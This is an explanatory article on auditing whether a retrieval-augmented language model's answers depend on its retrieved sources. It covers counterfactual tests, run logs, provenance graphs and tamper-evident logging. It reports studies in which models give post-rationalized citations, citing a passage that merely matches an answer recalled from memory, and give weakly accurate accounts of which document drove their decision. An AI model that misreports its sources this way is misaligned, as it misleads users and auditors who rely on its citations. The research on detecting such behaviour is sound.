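# Verifying that a language model's conclusion came from its retrieved sources

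## What it means for a retrieved source to drive a conclusion

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to a language model's input before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined two stores of knowledge. One is parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. The other is an outside index, which people can read and engineers can replace as the world changes. A conclusion can come from either store or both, and the text usually doesn't show which, so tracing a particular conclusion takes records and experiments.

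A run begins with a question. The model, or software acting for it, writes a search query. A program called a retriever ranks documents by how well they match the query and returns the best matches, and the surrounding software adds some or all of their text to the model's input. Any document, passage or sentence added this way is a source. The model then writes its next step, which may be a line of reasoning, another query or the conclusion. Early systems typically retrieved once per question, according to *ITER* (2026), while later ones search, examine the results and search again. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that "deep research" agents, built for questions that would take a person hours, often retrieve more than 20 times.

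The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a commercial version in which the model, Claude, decides when to search, Anthropic's servers run the search, the cycle can repeat, and the final answer carries citations. Questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, and comparisons can take ten or more. In newer versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they reach its input, so the text it receives may be quite different from the documents the search returned. The sample response answers a query about Claude Shannon's birth date with the date, a link to Wikipedia and a short quotation from the page. A model could produce the same response by recalling the date and then attaching the page, because Shannon's birth date is the sort of fact a large model may well have learned in training.

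Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Retrieval supplies a document stating that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers Berlin and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and cited a passage that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases. A reader can easily see that another document in their example, which says only that Berlin has the best nightlife, is the wrong one to cite for the capital. But when the model cites the document that does name the capital, reading that document can't reveal whether the citation was post-rationalized.

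In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to tell whether a model used a retrieved document when the document overlaps with its training data, because the model can generate text that looks faithful to the document from memory alone. This happens often enough to matter. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

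### Support and influence

Someone who says that an answer "came from" a document may mean that the document supports the answer, meaning that its text, read on its own, justifies the answer. They may also mean that the document influenced the answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently, or been less likely to give that answer, if the document had been absent or different.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) formally defines the two relations. Corroborative attribution checks whether a source contains the same words as a statement, says the same thing in other words, or logically entails it. The model plays no part in this comparison, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it. Contributive attribution measures how much a source mattered to this model's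 output. The paper defines it for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. An appendix sketches the version that matters for retrieval, which compares the output with what it would have been if the source had not been in the input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) builds on that version with a method for finding the parts of an input that led to a given statement.

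Comparing a model's outputs with and without a source requires a rule for what counts as a different output. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers when it has the source. If it answers "3,475,000 meters" without the source, only the wording has changed. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer makes the original claim, so the entailment rule of Worledge and colleagues counts the source as having contributed.

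A source can influence a conclusion without supporting it. For example, a retrieved report might give a company's third-quarter revenue as $2.1 billion, and the model might write that this was the company's revenue for the whole year. The figure came from the report, but the report does not support the claim. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a search for supporting passages may find nothing in such a case, whereas a search for passages that influenced the model leads to the line it misread. An auditor can then use that line to correct the error.

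In the Berlin case, the passage supports the answer without influencing it, because the passage is in the input but the model answers from memory. A passage supports a claim whether or not any system ever retrieved it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace what AI agents do. They also distinguish support and influence from mere exposure. Software may give ten passages to a step that depends on only one of them, and the record of what it gave looks the same for all ten.

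Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check support by comparing the document with the statement, but testing for a causal effect requires changing something, such as the retrieved documents, and running the model again.

### Necessity, sufficiency and content-following

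Such reruns test for counterfactual dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same input can yield different answers. Lewis's later, probabilistic definition therefore suits them better. It requires that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Estimating that likelihood takes repeated runs, so a single rerun with a different answer is weak evidence of dependence.

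Lewis also holds the past fixed up to about the moment of the change. An auditor following this approach removes the document but leaves the question, the earlier queries and the earlier steps unchanged. Testing what would have happened if the model had never searched requires a different experiment.

"The source drove the conclusion" then breaks up into three claims that an auditor can test separately:

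- **Necessity:** the conclusion fails without the source.
- **Sufficiency:** the source is enough to produce the conclusion.
- **Content-following:** when the source's content changes, the conclusion changes to match.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give exact definitions for necessity and sufficiency. Let $x$ mean that the source is in the input and $y$ that the model reaches the conclusion, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their opposites. A subscript marks what an experimenter imposes, so $y'_{x'}$ reads "no conclusion, had the source been absent". The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

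$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y').$$

The probability of necessity ($PN$) is the probability that removing the source would have prevented the conclusion, in runs where the source was present and the model reached the conclusion. The probability of sufficiency ($PS$) is the probability that adding the source would have produced the conclusion, in runs where the source was absent and the model did not reach it.

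Frequencies alone do not in general fix either number. They do set limits when the auditor, and not the model, decides which runs include the source. Write $p_1$ for the share of runs with the source that reach the conclusion and $p_0$ for the share without it. If $p_1$ is at least as large as $p_0$, then

$$PN \ge \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad PS \ge \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

Both bounds become equalities if adding the source never turns a run away from the conclusion. Suppose 80 percent of runs reach the conclusion with the source and 10 percent without it. The probability of necessity ($PN$) is then at least 0.875, and the probability of sufficiency ($PS$) is at least 0.78. For Berlin, a capable model would presumably reach the answer in every run, with or without the source. $PN$ is then zero, and $PS$ is undefined because no run lacks the answer.

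Logs of ordinary use do not meet the condition about who decides which documents the model sees, because a document tends to appear when the model has searched for something like it. A model already likely to give a particular answer may write queries that favor documents supporting that answer.

In practice, researchers use simpler rules. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) withhold a piece of information and sample four new answers. If the original answer agreed with the information, they count it as influential when at most one new answer agrees, non-influential when three or four do, and leave it unscored when two do. If the original answer did not agree, they count the information as non-influential. They state that this measures dependence, not internal reliance. If a model copied "Berlin" from a passage but would have answered "Berlin" without it, the rule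 would still label the passage non-influential.

Philosophers call this difficulty preemption. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire only because he sees the other shoot. That shot causes the dictator's death, even though he would have died without it. Similarly, if a document is removed, the model may give the same answer from memory or from another document that states the same fact. An unchanged answer therefore does not show that the model ignored the removed document.

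If removing a source changes a model's answer, the source's content may not be the reason, because even irrelevant text can affect the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on six models, using questions the models could answer correctly without added text. When an unrelated passage preceded the question, the models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60 percent of cases. Replacing the source with an irrelevant passage of the same length is therefore a fairer comparison than deleting it.

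Content-following deals with this more directly, since the source stays in place and only a fact in it changes. An auditor could edit the passage to name Bonn as the capital and see whether the model answers Bonn. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this at scale with questions about scientific papers. For each question, they changed one fact that determined the answer, updated every mention that depended on it and left the rest of the paper alone. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after on-policy distillation, a form of training in which a larger model supervises text that the smaller one generates.

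| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy on the edited papers | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the old answer after the edit, among questions answered correctly on the original | 20.1% | 35.8% |

Judged by ordinary accuracy alone, the model improved, but its answers had come to depend less on the papers it was given. Rewording the papers without changing the facts preserved most of the accuracy gain, which suggests that the changed facts, rather than editing itself, caused the problem.

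A model that still answers Berlin after the passage is altered may have processed the passage and rejected it because it conflicts with training, so that answer doesn't show that the passage went unused. Xu and colleagues score abandoning the old answer separately from giving the new one, because a model can do the first without the second. If the model answers Bonn, the passage can control its answer when passage and memory disagree. The original passage agreed with the model's memory, so memory alone might have been enough to produce the original answer.

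### Two meanings of "architectural layer"

Another way to test an inference is to disable part of the system and see whether the inference fails. People sometimes call this removing an "architectural layer", which can mean a system component or a model layer. A system component is part of the software around the model, such as the retriever, memory store, planner or monitor. A model layer is one of the stacked processing stages inside the neural network.

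Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer has two main parts. The first part, attention, lets each token's position take in information from earlier positions, with weights that the network computes for every input. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward part, then transforms each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a retrieved passage can affect the word "Berlin" in the answer only through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

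*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) recounts that researchers have characterized the feed-forward parts as associative memories. Roughly, attention carries the documents and the feed-forward parts carry what the model learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two failures that fit this division: attention heads that do not retain the context during generation, and feed-forward parts that overwrite it with stored knowledge. But attention also carries the words of the question, which the model needs to look up the right fact in memory. *From Parameters to Answers* also notes that knowing where a fact is stored does not explain how the model accesses it from a question.

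The two meanings require different tests. Switching off the retriever shows whether the system still reaches the conclusion without any documents. This requires only control of the software. Blocking attention from the answer to the passage's tokens in chosen layers keeps the passage in the input but cuts one route by which its content could reach the answer. That requires access to the network's internals, which companies that sell a model as a service generally don't give outsiders. If the system no longer reaches the conclusion without the retriever, the auditor still doesn't know which model layers carried the information. Disabling a layer may also prevent the system from reaching the conclusion because the model needed that layer for something other than the document.

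An audit can start with the easiest checks and leave the most demanding experiments for last. The auditor first records the run, because later tests depend on knowing which text reached the model and when. The auditor then compares the model's citations and stated reasoning with the documents, which can show whether the documents support the conclusion but not whether they influenced it. Tracing the conclusion back through the intermediate steps narrows the list of sources worth testing. The auditor removes or alters those sources and reruns the model, then tests whether the model could have reached the same conclusion from parametric memory. After that, the auditor disables the system's components one at a time and, if the network is accessible, finally tests its layers and attention.

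## Recording the run and what the log alone shows

An auditor who later wants to rerun a step with one document missing needs everything that went into that step. The event log, which is the time-stamped record that the software around the model writes during a run, should therefore contain:

- every search query and the ranked results it returned, with the version of the document collection
- the documents that the software actually passed to the model, with their text
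- the exact input to each model call, including instructions and earlier steps
- the model's version and sampling settings
- the model's outputs, including any written reasoning
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- every read from and write to the memory store, where an agent keeps notes between steps or sessions
- identifiers that connect all of these to the step they belong to

The ranked results and the documents shown to the model need separate entries because software often drops lower-ranked results or shortens documents to save space. A web address can't replace the text, since the page may change before the audit. The exact input matters because the software assembles it from parts, and a record of the parts doesn't show their order or what the software cut. Marking where each document begins and ends in the input helps an auditor later remove one without disturbing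 the rest. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and sometimes a seed, a number that makes the random choices more repeatable.

Here is an invented log for the Berlin example, with one retrieval and one model call:

```
event:       evt_02
type:        retrieval
run:         run_7
time:        10:04:11.200
started by:  evt_01 (the user's question)
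query:       capital of Germany
collection:  version 2026-11-30
ranked:      doc_4 (0.95), doc_9 (0.87), doc_2 (0.61)
shown:       doc_4, doc_9

event:       evt_03
type:        model call
run:         run_7
time:        10:04:11.950
started by:  evt_02
model:       example-model, version 2026-10-01
settings:    temperature 0.7, top_p 1.0, seed 100
input:       Answer using the documents below.
             What is the capital of Germany?
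             doc_4: The capital of Germany is Berlin.
             doc_9: Berlin has the best nightlife in Germany.
input hash:  9f2c41...
output:      The capital of Germany is Berlin (doc_4).
```

The retriever ranked three documents, but the model received only two. The input hash is a short code that the software computes from the whole input. Changing even one character changes the hash, so an auditor can quickly check whether a rerun used the same text.

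Logs that companies already keep may lack much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the query, the retrieved documents and the model's input and output, but all of these fields are off unless an engineer turns them on. Boyu Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions were still in development and had no official release as of August 21, 2026.

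The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, but the requirement does not mention retrieved documents (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A July 2026 amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

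### From a log to a provenance graph

A log lists events in order, but an auditor tracing a conclusion also needs to know how the events connect. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 71 works, represent a run as a provenance graph, a network of points joined by labeled links.

Some points in the graph are evidence units, such as queries, documents, memory items and answers, which have content that can be compared with other content. The other points are execution units, which are events such as a retrieval call or a reasoning step, each with an actor, a start time and an end time. A single log entry often contains both kinds, so the first step in building the graph is to split the entries. In the sample log, evt_02 becomes a retrieval call, a query and three documents, and evt_03 becomes a model call and an answer.

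The auditor then adds links. Wang and colleagues define nine relations in four families:

| Family | Relation | Meaning | How an auditor establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One item's content justifies a claim or an action | Read both |
| Semantic support | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Read both |
| Semantic support | Invalidate | A later item, at least as authoritative, makes an earlier one unusable as a basis | Read both and compare authority and dates |
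| Content derivation | Derive | One item came from copying, summarizing or otherwise transforming another | Check whether one is a transformation of the other |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | An item or event made a step happen at all | Rerun, or read the log if the software starts the step automatically |
| Causal dependence | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if an item or earlier step had been absent or different | Rerun with a change, or track the flow of information |
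| Procedural dependence | Use | A step took an item as input | Read the log |
| Procedural dependence | Generate | A step produced an item | Read the log |
| Procedural dependence | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, if the memory store keeps versions |

Influence corresponds to the two causal relations. Separating these from the other relations makes some common failures easier to describe. For example, the misread revenue claim has a Derive link from the company's report but no Support link. When a false note in an agent's memory leads the agent to send a payment, the note triggers the payment but does not support anything.

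For the sample run, the auditor can draw Use links from the model call to doc_4 and doc_9, and a Generate link from the model call to the answer. Anyone who reads doc_4 can add that it supports the answer. A Derive link from doc_4 to the answer is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues rule out a Derive link when the model produced a claim from parametric memory while a document happened to be in its input. In the Berlin case, the auditor can't tell from the matching words whether that happened.

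Every link also has an origin, which determines how strong it is as evidence. The software records instrumented links during the run. A person or another model assigns inferred links afterwards, by judgment or testing. Declared links are the model's assertions, such as its citations. Wang and colleagues reserve a fourth label for links that a program computes from the rest of the graph. Use and Generate links are always instrumented, but Support links never are, because support depends on what the texts mean. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest. They include links from the model's written reasoning in this group, because that reasoning is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

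The survey's most important point for an auditor is that Depend-on links are always inferred. Whether one step depended on another is a question of what would have happened without it, and even the most detailed log records only what did happen. Trigger links are a partial exception. If the software starts a model call whenever a search returns, the log can record that the search triggered the call, because the call would not have run without the search. This explains why the model ran at that moment, but not why it answered "Berlin".

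Wang and colleagues advise against logging every token, because finer logging costs more and still yields no Depend-on links. They recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a fixed procedure for judging support. That procedure has to define in advance how strongly a source must justify a claim to count as support, or two careful readers may label the same claim and source differently.

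### What a complete log can settle

A complete log shows which documents each model call received and in what order, which is enough to answer some questions without a rerun. If the model gave a figure at step 5 and first received the document containing it at step 8, the document did not produce the figure at step 5. If the document had arrived first, the order alone would not establish that the model got the figure from it.

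An auditor can also use the log to rule out a document. In the sample run, doc_2 never reached the model, so its text did not contribute to the answer unless it did so indirectly. Another model call might have read the document and passed on a summary, or an earlier session might have stored something from it in memory. Similarly, if an agent writes a program to count the search results that name Berlin, the count depends on every result, including those whose text never entered the model's input. The auditor therefore has to trace summaries, memory items and tool results back to the documents behind them, which for memory may mean reading logs from weeks before.

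Ruling out a document does not rule out its content, because the model may have learned the same facts in training.

These exclusions also depend on the log being complete, which is hard to check from the log itself. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a system's log with one from a reference setup that records everything, though they note that the field has no agreed measure of completeness. For a single run, the model's exact input is the best evidence, because an auditor can search it for the document's text without relying on the retrieval entries. The auditor can also roughly check the log against the provider's count of input tokens. If the count is far higher than the logged text would need, the model probably received something the log lacks.

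Within these limits, the auditor can use the log to list every document a step could have depended on. These are the documents the step used, either directly or through something made from them. The list may include documents that the step used but did not depend on.

### Why "retrieved just before" does not mean "caused"

In the sample log, the model received doc_4 and then answered "Berlin", citing it. A post-rationalized citation could leave the same log, including the hash.

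Longer runs offer more ways to misidentify the source of a conclusion. Suppose an agent writes at step 2 that a drug probably won approval in 2019, searches for confirmation, finds a page giving 2019 and states that year as its conclusion. The page came just before the conclusion, but the agent had the answer before it searched. In another run, the agent might read the decisive report at step 3 and then make fifteen more searches that change nothing, so an auditor who credited the latest retrieval would name the wrong document.

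For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their nine relations. The points in their graph carry timestamps, but the graph shows one step depending on another only if someone adds a link and can say where that link came from. In their example, an agent retrieves a webpage and later sends an email. A plain log shows both events but may not show whether the recipient's address came from the webpage, the user's instructions or the model's reasoning. Finding the address on the webpage would be a good reason to test that page, but it wouldn't prove that the agent got the address there, since the user might have supplied the same one.

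### Two designs: AgentTrace and ActiveGraph

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a way to add logging to an existing agent without rewriting it. Their software wraps the agent's functions, so that each call writes an entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It keeps three kinds of record:

- Operational records list the functions that ran, how long they took and what came back.
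- Cognitive records cover exchanges with the model, including any reasoning that the software can separate from the answer.
- Contextual records cover access to outside systems, such as websites, databases and file stores.

All three share identifiers and timestamps, so an auditor can match a database search to the function call that made it.

One weakness of AgentTrace for testing sources is that many of its entries hold summaries of arguments, queries and results, which may be enough to find a bug but not to rebuild a model's exact input. AgentTrace also describes its records as causally linked, but the links are based on time order and how calls were nested, so they are mostly procedural in the survey's terms.

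*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system built around its event log rather than one with a log added later. Small routines called behaviors run when particular events occur. A behavior may call a model or a tool, and it adds new events to the log. The agent's working state is a graph that the software computes by reading the log from the beginning, so the same log always produces the same graph, and the state can't change without a new event in the log.

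Because a model's answers can vary between runs, ActiveGraph stores every model response under a hash of the complete request. During replay, it uses the stored response instead of calling the model. In strict mode, it reruns the behaviors, compares the new events with the recorded ones and reports the first difference. This exposes hidden inputs, such as the time when a behavior reads the clock. In permissive mode, it calls the model again for any request that has changed.

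The stored responses also let a user branch a run without repeating earlier model calls. The software copies the events up to a chosen point and continues from there as a separate run with the user's change. If someone branches a 200-step run at step 150, the new run reuses the first 149 steps. ActiveGraph can then list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs. An auditor could withhold a document this way while leaving everything before the branch unchanged.

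Nakajima demonstrates the system with an agent that researches three sample companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The resulting graph had 93 objects joined by 76 relations. The objects included 24 questions, 9 documents, 25 claims and 25 pieces of evidence. Nakajima reports that each claim can be traced to the model request that produced it and to the document it came from. Running the demonstration again gave identical counts.

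The demonstration used recorded responses and no live model, so its repeatability shows only that the bookkeeping works, not that any claim depended on its document. The "caused_by" field on an ActiveGraph event points to the event that set it off, so it is a Trigger link at best. Likewise, a "derived_from" link shows that the system connected a claim to a document, not that the model would have written something else without that document.

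Finding that out would require branching the run, withholding the document and letting a live model answer. *Decision4Rec* (2026), which describes a recommendation system built on ActiveGraph, notes that the software can do something similar by branching a log without one interaction, but the paper does not measure the effect. It also warns that a model hosted by another company may not repeat its answer to an identical request.

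### Whether to trust the log

The company that runs an agent usually also writes and stores its log. That is fine when the company's own engineers are looking for a bug, but an outside auditor may be investigating something the company would prefer to hide.

Wang and colleagues distinguish logs that are simply written down from tamper-evident logs, where later changes leave a trace, and attested logs, where a trusted party or device certifies the record. The published descriptions of the systems they reviewed did not establish either protection. In the systems as described, the operator could later edit, shorten or reorder the logs, but some systems may have protections that their papers omit. AgentTrace and ActiveGraph both use append-only logs, which means the software only adds entries, but someone with access to the file may still be able to rewrite it.

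Input hashes offer little protection by themselves, since a person who alters the text can compute a new hash to match. A standard remedy is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. An operator who changes an old entry must then recompute every later hash to keep the log consistent, and the new hashes won't match the ones the outsider holds.

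Wang and colleagues suggest that committing to a log's structure, meaning its points, links and order, may be enough. This would let a verifier detect deletions and reordering without seeing confidential contents. It is probably not enough for an audit of sources, because someone could replace a document's text while leaving the structure intact. Adding a hash of each document's text would reveal that change while keeping the text private.

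None of these measures helps if the software omitted a document or recorded it wrongly. An auditor can look for such errors by comparing the log with records that the operator does not control, such as the model provider's record of the requests it received. An attested log can still contain incorrect inferred links, such as someone's mistaken judgment that a document supports a claim.

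## Checking the citations and reasoning the model writes

The log records what the model received, but the only account of why the model reached its conclusion is the one it wrote. That account may be a citation, a reply to someone who asks for the source, or written reasoning that mentions a document. These are all declared links. They aren't sufficient evidence on their own because they are text the model produced, not a record of its computation. But checking them takes little work, because the auditor already has the text and needs only a few reruns.

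Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reader can check the first condition in the log and the second by reading the document. For the third, they describe how the model should respond to two changes. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it some other way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

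### The planting test

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document just because a phrase from its answer had been added to it. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model had answered from five retrieved passages, they took a short phrase to which it had attached a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The phrase alone stated no fact, so the model had no good reason to cite that document for it. The model still did so in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

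In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
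3. The model answers again with the same prompt. It always picks the likeliest next word, so chance plays no part.
4. A program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and records whether it cites the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer and cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

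The control reruns the model on the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the share of citations that the planted words caused:

$$\text{Attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{control})$$

When the altered passage was one the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate was zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. When the researchers swapped in a passage from another question, they had to measure the control rate. The model and three others cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

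| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

These are attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RAGTruth uses web pages and longer answers, while the other datasets use Wikipedia, so a rate from one dataset may not hold for another.

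The last column shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan also scored those runs more loosely, counting a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer. The raw rates were between 79 and 90 percent, but this was entirely because of how the researchers had selected the passages, not because of post-rationalization. The model had already cited those passages for other sentences, so the control rate was 100 percent, and planting words made the model cite them less often.

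This artefact does not explain the 55 percent from 2024, because Wallat and colleagues looked for a citation on the original phrase. Their 57 percent doesn't need correcting for the missing control either, if Command R+ gives the same answer to the same input. The 12 percent for random documents may include a few citations that the model would have given those documents anyway.

Wallat and colleagues scored only reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time, and this probably raised the 2024 figures. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four-word spans came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers even with nothing planted, so reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself. The 12 percent is 116 of 936 scored reruns, from a full set of 1,344 questions. If the same filter applied to the relevant but uncited documents, 57 percent of scored reruns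 could be as little as 36 percent of all reruns.

That is still far above Qwen's rates, though the citation format may explain part of the gap. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document to the original citation. Qwen's prompt allowed only one citation per sentence, so it had to cite the altered passage instead of the original one.

Neither experiment measures how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. When a citation moves, it shows that matching words were enough to make the model cite a different passage, so the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from. But Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A citation that does not move may still be unfaithful, because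 the model could have recalled the answer both times and matched it to the same passage.

Khan and Bhuyan found no detectable improvement in citation faithfulness among three models trained to search. The developers of these agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, had started from the same Qwen model and rewarded it for correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the original model on any dataset. R-Search was worse on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected any change of about seven points or more. It gave every model the same passages and disabled searching, so it can't rule out a benefit that appears only when the agents choose their own queries. But the agents' reward never depended on whether a citation was faithful, so there was little reason to expect their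 citations to improve.

### Why citations follow matching words

Citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes inside the network. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of simple factual questions twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, from one run into the other to see which activations made the citation appear or disappear.

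The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The activations at the answer itself were not among those that most affected the decision. Amplifying the parts of the network that promote citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The experiment used one small model and very short documents, so other models may decide differently.

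In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often answers from memory carry citations. They replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory. In the four larger models they tested (3 to 14 billion parameters), 89 to 100 percent of claims from memory carried a citation, as did 93 to 98 percent of claims that followed the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

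Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, a program that judges whether a passage entails a claim. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from memory from those that came from the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing, when it answers from memory, a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This explains ordinary runs well, since memory and passage usually agree and even a perfect check of support would approve the citation. It explains their own experiment less well, because the passages there no longer contained the number the model gave. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, so the check's failure is partly due to the program itself.

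### Asking the model for its source

An auditor can also ask the model which document most influenced its decision. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, each with a set of documents that disagreed, and asked it to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then ran a leave-one-out test, removing each document in turn and measuring how far the probability of "yes" moved. For 26 percent of the questions, the model had named the document whose removal had the largest effect.

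With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed roughly 11 percent of the time, so the model's replies contained some information, but far too little to rely on. The test was also hard. Giving this model all the documents at once changed its probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so the most influential document may often have had only slightly more influence than the next.

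*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler question of whether a model's answer came from the document at all. Each layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which attention uses when the model produces later tokens. The researchers had four models answer factual questions with a one-sentence document in the input. They then edited the stored numbers and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

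If the model looked back at the document to decide its reply, changing the document's stored numbers should change the reply. But removing those numbers, or replacing them with another document's, changed 0 percent of replies in all four models, even though the models could quote the replacement. The researchers then replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had a different document but the same question and answer wording. This switched 100 percent of replies to match the other run. The reply therefore depends on information the model stored while processing the question and answer.

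This makes a source report more than a guess after the fact, but it doesn't make the report reliable. The leftover state might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was there, and Afendulev and colleagues say they can't tell which from their experiments. Adjusting the same kind of state while two of the models were answering switched which source they answered from in 51 to 85 percent of cases, so the state has some connection with whether a model uses a source.

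Their setup also includes a case similar to the Berlin one. The researchers kept only facts that the model could state without help, so when a document stated the same fact and the model named it as its source, the run does not show that the model needed the document. The percentages also cover only runs in which, before any edit, the model's answer and source report matched what the researchers expected. The model's source report gives an auditor a reason to test the source it names, whether that is the document or the model's own memory.

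### Deleting and altering written steps

An auditor can do more with written reasoning than with a citation, because the model's earlier steps are part of the input for its later ones. The auditor can delete a step, let the model continue, and see what changes.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define dependence between steps this way. Let $q$ be the question, $S$ the sentences written so far, and $M(q, S)$ the sentence the model writes next. That next step, $s_t$, depends on an earlier step $s_c$ if deleting $s_c$ changes its meaning:

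$$M(q,\, S \setminus \{s_c\}) \not\equiv M(q,\, S)$$

Here $S \setminus \{s_c\}$ is the same text without step $s_c$, and $\not\equiv$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The definition excludes the step immediately before $s_t$, because a model missing that step would just write it again. The researchers made the model always choose the most likely next word so that chance wouldn't affect the comparison. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded those in between.

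They then tested whether people can see these dependencies by reading. Eighty adults with university degrees each answered 50 questions about reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems. Each question marked one step and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the only earlier step of the four whose deletion changed the marked step. They also saw how the marked step would begin after the deletion. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. The most popular choice was right on only 40 percent of questions.

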